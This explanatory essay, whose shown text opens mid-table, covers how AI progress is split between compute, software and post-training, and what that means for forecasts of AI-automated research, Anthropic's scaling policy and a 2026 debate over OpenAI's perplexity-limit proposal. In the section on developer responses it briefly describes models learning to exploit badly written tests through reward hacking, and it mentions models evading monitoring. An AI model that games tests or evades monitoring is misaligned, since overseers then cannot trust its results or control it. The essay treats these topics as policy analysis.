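| o1's advantage over GPT-4o | Yes | Nearly, if both have the same base model | Only Aschenbrenner's conditional ratio |
| GPT-4's rise from 30% to 38% on METR's tasks | Several together | Yes, but only as a group | No |
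| The index's steeper trend since 2024 | Several candidates | No | No |
| Fable 5.2's points above the trend | No | No | No |

Ruan and colleagues met all three conditions with little compute by using smaller models to predict the results for larger ones. AI companies could do the same for new post-training methods by testing them on small models and publishing the gain they expect in a large model before releasing it.

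## What the categories change in forecasts and safety policy

A technique's category affects forecasts and safety rules, even though it doesn't change what a model can do, because many of these forecasts and rules cover one category and leave out another. For example, someone who predicts the rate of software progress or proposes a limit on effective compute has to decide whether to count post-training.

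### Four ways to divide progress

| Scheme | Where post-training goes | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: compute, algorithmic efficiency, unhobbling | Unhobbling | How much more could a developer get from an existing base model? |
| Epoch AI: compute and software | Its FLOP under compute, its methods and data under software | How much training compute will a given capability need next year? |
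| Byrnes: five kinds of algorithmic progress | Mostly in a group that Byrnes doesn't express as efficiency | Which improvements can continue, and which will run out? |
| Compute, software and inference compute | Training methods under software, longer thinking under inference | What does a capability cost each time someone uses it? |

Aschenbrenner would count the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1 as an unhobbling, Epoch AI would count it as software progress, and Byrnes would leave it out of efficiency. An analyst who tracks inference compute separately would split o1's gain between training and longer thinking.

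*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides progress into five kinds: improvements to the core learning algorithm, methods that make long context practical, optimisations for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as RLHF, reasoning training and tools. This scheme is the most useful for judging how long a trend can last. Gains from optimisation, for example, can't keep multiplying every year, because a chip can't run faster than its maximum speed and a number can't take up less than one bit. Byrnes guesses that engineers might make a hasty first version of a training setup 20 times more efficient, but one they had already improved for months perhaps 3 times more efficient.

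Byrnes made the list because of an older debate about how suddenly AI could overtake people. If researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they start on a new kind of system, a future kind of AI could become very capable soon after it first works. Byrnes thinks the history of language models is weak evidence for this view, because core learning algorithms have improved fairly little since the transformer.

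### Software progress when AI does the research

The choice of category matters a great deal in forecasts about AI that automates AI research. Better software would give developers more automated researchers, or more capable ones, which would improve the software further. Forecasters call a rapid version of this loop a software intelligence explosion. It would have to run largely on the chips developers already had.

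Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research, r:

r = (doublings of software efficiency) / (doublings of cumulative research effort)

If doubling all the research effort so far also doubles efficiency, r is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

Suppose cumulative research effort doubles twice a year. Software progress of 3x a year is 1.58 doublings, so r is 0.79. Progress of 10x a year is 3.32 doublings, so r is 1.66.

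If AI does all the research, and research effort per month grows in proportion to software efficiency, the next doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but the previous doubling has doubled the effort available each month. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before. Progress slows down if r is below 1 and accelerates if r is above 1. Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last when r is 0.79, and 24% less time when r is 1.66.

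Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in 2025, noted that published estimates of r relied on software progress of 3x a year, a rate they considered too low. They use "software" broadly, in contrast to hardware, so it includes post-training, but the 3x figure is based on loss and excludes post-training. The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 forecast, also works with effective compute. In the notes for its 2025 update, it adds post-training to software progress where other estimates omit it.

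In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho writes that replacing 3x with his best guess of 10x should raise estimates of r several-fold. By the definition above, they would only about double, because 10x is 2.1 times as many doublings as 3x. That could still change the forecast, since the published estimates lie on both sides of 1.

If a higher rate of software progress includes gains from better data and post-training, the measure of research effort should also include what developers pay for expert-written examples and training environments. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. If this spending has grown faster than the rest of research, including it would lower r. Ho also suspects that software progress may have sped up only recently, with the rise of post-training. Dividing a recent rate of progress by an older rate of growth in research effort would make r too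 high.

### Gains that need more training compute

Some software progress appears only when developers train larger models, as with the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs. Developers couldn't rely on this progress in a loop that ran on a fixed stock of chips. If 1.5 of the 3.32 yearly doublings in the invented case came from larger training runs, only 1.82 would come from research, and r would fall from 1.66 to 0.91. The loop could then fade even though the overall rate of progress was the same 10x a year.

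Ho knows of no model of the software intelligence explosion that includes this effect. Some models assume that only research effort matters, while others add the compute that researchers use for experiments. Both kinds credit research with gains that came partly from larger training runs.

Reasoning training could help AI speed up AI research, or it could run into the same limit on compute. A better reinforcement learning (RL) method can improve a model on the same chips, but a tenfold larger RL budget takes compute from something else. Longer thinking also uses compute. If every automated researcher used ten times as many tokens, the same chips could run only a tenth as many researchers, so the extra thinking would have to make each one much more productive. The best argument for listing inference compute separately is that grouping all of this under "software" hides that trade-off.

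Better data might avoid part of the bottleneck. Ho suggests AI researchers could perhaps keep improving models by building better RL environments, though nobody knows how far this would go. Testing new ideas also takes compute. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale. Conversely, RLHF and reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. An AI researcher limited to small experiments could therefore miss the next technique that works only on larger models.

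After weighing the faster rate against the compute bottleneck, Ho thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before, but still possible. He gives roughly a 15% chance to an extreme version, in which software improves by five orders of magnitude in one year.

### Effective compute in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to test its models for dangerous abilities, has used effective compute to decide when tests are due. The first version, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also required them every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The October 2024 version kept the factor of four and set the other interval at six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic measured this progress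 in calendar time because it had no metric for its effect.

At the policy's informal estimate of 3x a year for post-training, six months of progress yields a gain of about 1.7x, and a fourfold gain takes about 15 months. The calendar rule would therefore usually require a test long before post-training had contributed as much as the compute rule allows.

That reassurance depends on steady progress. Early reasoning training was worth roughly 10x on some benchmarks, and it arrived within months. A developer who assumed 3x a year would have expected a gain of that size to take about two years. The compute rule would catch such a jump only if the developer estimated effective compute from tests of the finished model rather than from the base model's prediction loss.

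Anthropic has revised the policy since 2024, but the choice between those two kinds of measurement came up again in late 2026, when OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on AI development.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, the measure of how well a base model predicts text. He also published OpenAI's figures, which companies rarely do. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central proposal that developers agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone.

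*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses OpenAI's data on 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on text from OpenAI's own codebase that was held out of training. It fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

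Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities once log-perplexity enters a range of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if he uses natural logarithms. OpenAI's models would have taken about eleven months to cross that range at the earlier pace but would take about seven weeks at the recent pace, which leaves little time to agree on a limit.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a broader case for limits on how far AI may exceed people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that passing each threshold should require proof of adequate safeguards. They favour perplexity as a shared measure and call it the "closest approximation of model IQ". But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter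 than people AI can get*, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as the basis for a limit. A lab that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss can double its effective compute without using more FLOP, so a limit on loss would stop it but a limit on FLOP would not. One METR researcher, speaking personally, preferred perplexity because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

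| Limit on | Larger pre-training runs | More efficient pre-training | RL and other post-training | Tools and longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Covered | Not covered | Covers only the compute used | Not covered |
| Perplexity of the base model | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Capability of the finished model | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered if the tests include them |

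In Aschenbrenner's terms, a perplexity limit would cap effective compute and leave unhobbling free.

### What text prediction misses

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he thinks basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks: loss doesn't register progress from RL, developers can easily manipulate it, and the limit would push them towards more RL.

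OpenAI's models illustrate the first drawback. The table shows the combined capability scores that Kaplan cites, as given in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similar to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
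| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A falling limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Perplexity would not have reflected any of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3. The record score on Epoch AI's similar index took about a year and a half to rise 22 points at the pace it reached after April 2024.

The same pattern appears over a longer period. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Pre-training started to improve again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may hide some earlier improvement, and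 acknowledges that its test set is small. Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the most direct estimate of how much a perplexity limit would leave out. Ivanov collected 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured how well their base models predicted text written after their training data ended. He fitted a linear equation that predicts each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date.

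At the same perplexity, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of that pace (95% interval: 35% to 75%) remained when perplexity was held fixed. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages, code or other text. This answers one criticism of OpenAI's chart, that a test on code favours recent models because developers have trained them more heavily on code.

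Besides unhobbling, the 52% includes longer thinking and any pre-training data that improves benchmark scores without improving the prediction of ordinary text. It may also include distillation. If some open-weight developers trained on the outputs of stronger closed models, their progress at fixed perplexity depended partly on the closed models' better pre-training, which a limit on every lab would restrict.

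Ivanov concludes that a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for closed models. He isn't confident that it does, especially because developers under a limit would focus on post-training and inference. If moving staff and chips to RL raised progress at fixed perplexity from 6.9 to 10 points a year, a limit would slow overall progress by only a quarter. Halving the pace could still be worthwhile, as Ivanov says, and might even be the right amount.

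### How developers might respond to a limit

Kaplan considers a shift towards RL a safety problem in itself, because RL may carry a greater risk of teaching a model to act against its developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model might, for example, learn to exploit a badly written test instead of doing the task. A limit that pushed developers to build RL environments faster could therefore slow capability growth and still increase the risk from each new model. Lorica also cites a concern from Kaplan's reply that developers could use the delay to find better training methods.

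Developers could also raise a model's perplexity on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A real attempt would be harder to spot. Kaplan thinks developers could change training to worsen the measured loss at almost no cost and leave the model just as capable.

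Comparisons between companies are unreliable even when everyone is honest. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 0.80, while one that splits it into 1,250 has an average of 0.64 and appears much closer to a limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this problem, and Ivanov made a similar correction. The companies would still need a shared set of test passages that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI's private code can't serve that purpose.

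Pachocki anticipated several of these objections. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the challenges he named, including comparing labs and accounting for progress outside pre-training. He had also proposed using perplexity together with other measurements, so Kaplan's criticism applies most strongly to a limit on perplexity alone. Larsen and his colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, analysed a simple version of such a limit, under which labs would train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They thought it would be good, but worse than other proposals for slowing development, and best as part of a broader set of rules.

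Kaplan also suggests tracking the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would reflect the effects of post-training, but they come later than measurements of loss. A developer can check loss during pre-training and stop before RL begins, whereas tests of a finished model can detect that it has crossed a limit only after the fact.

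Capability tests would also need fixed rules about tools, scaffolds and inference compute. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and 100% in another, so whether it exceeded a safety limit of 80% would depend on the software around it. Evaluators should test models in the strongest setup they can reasonably build, because a weak one would again leave out part of the unhobbling.
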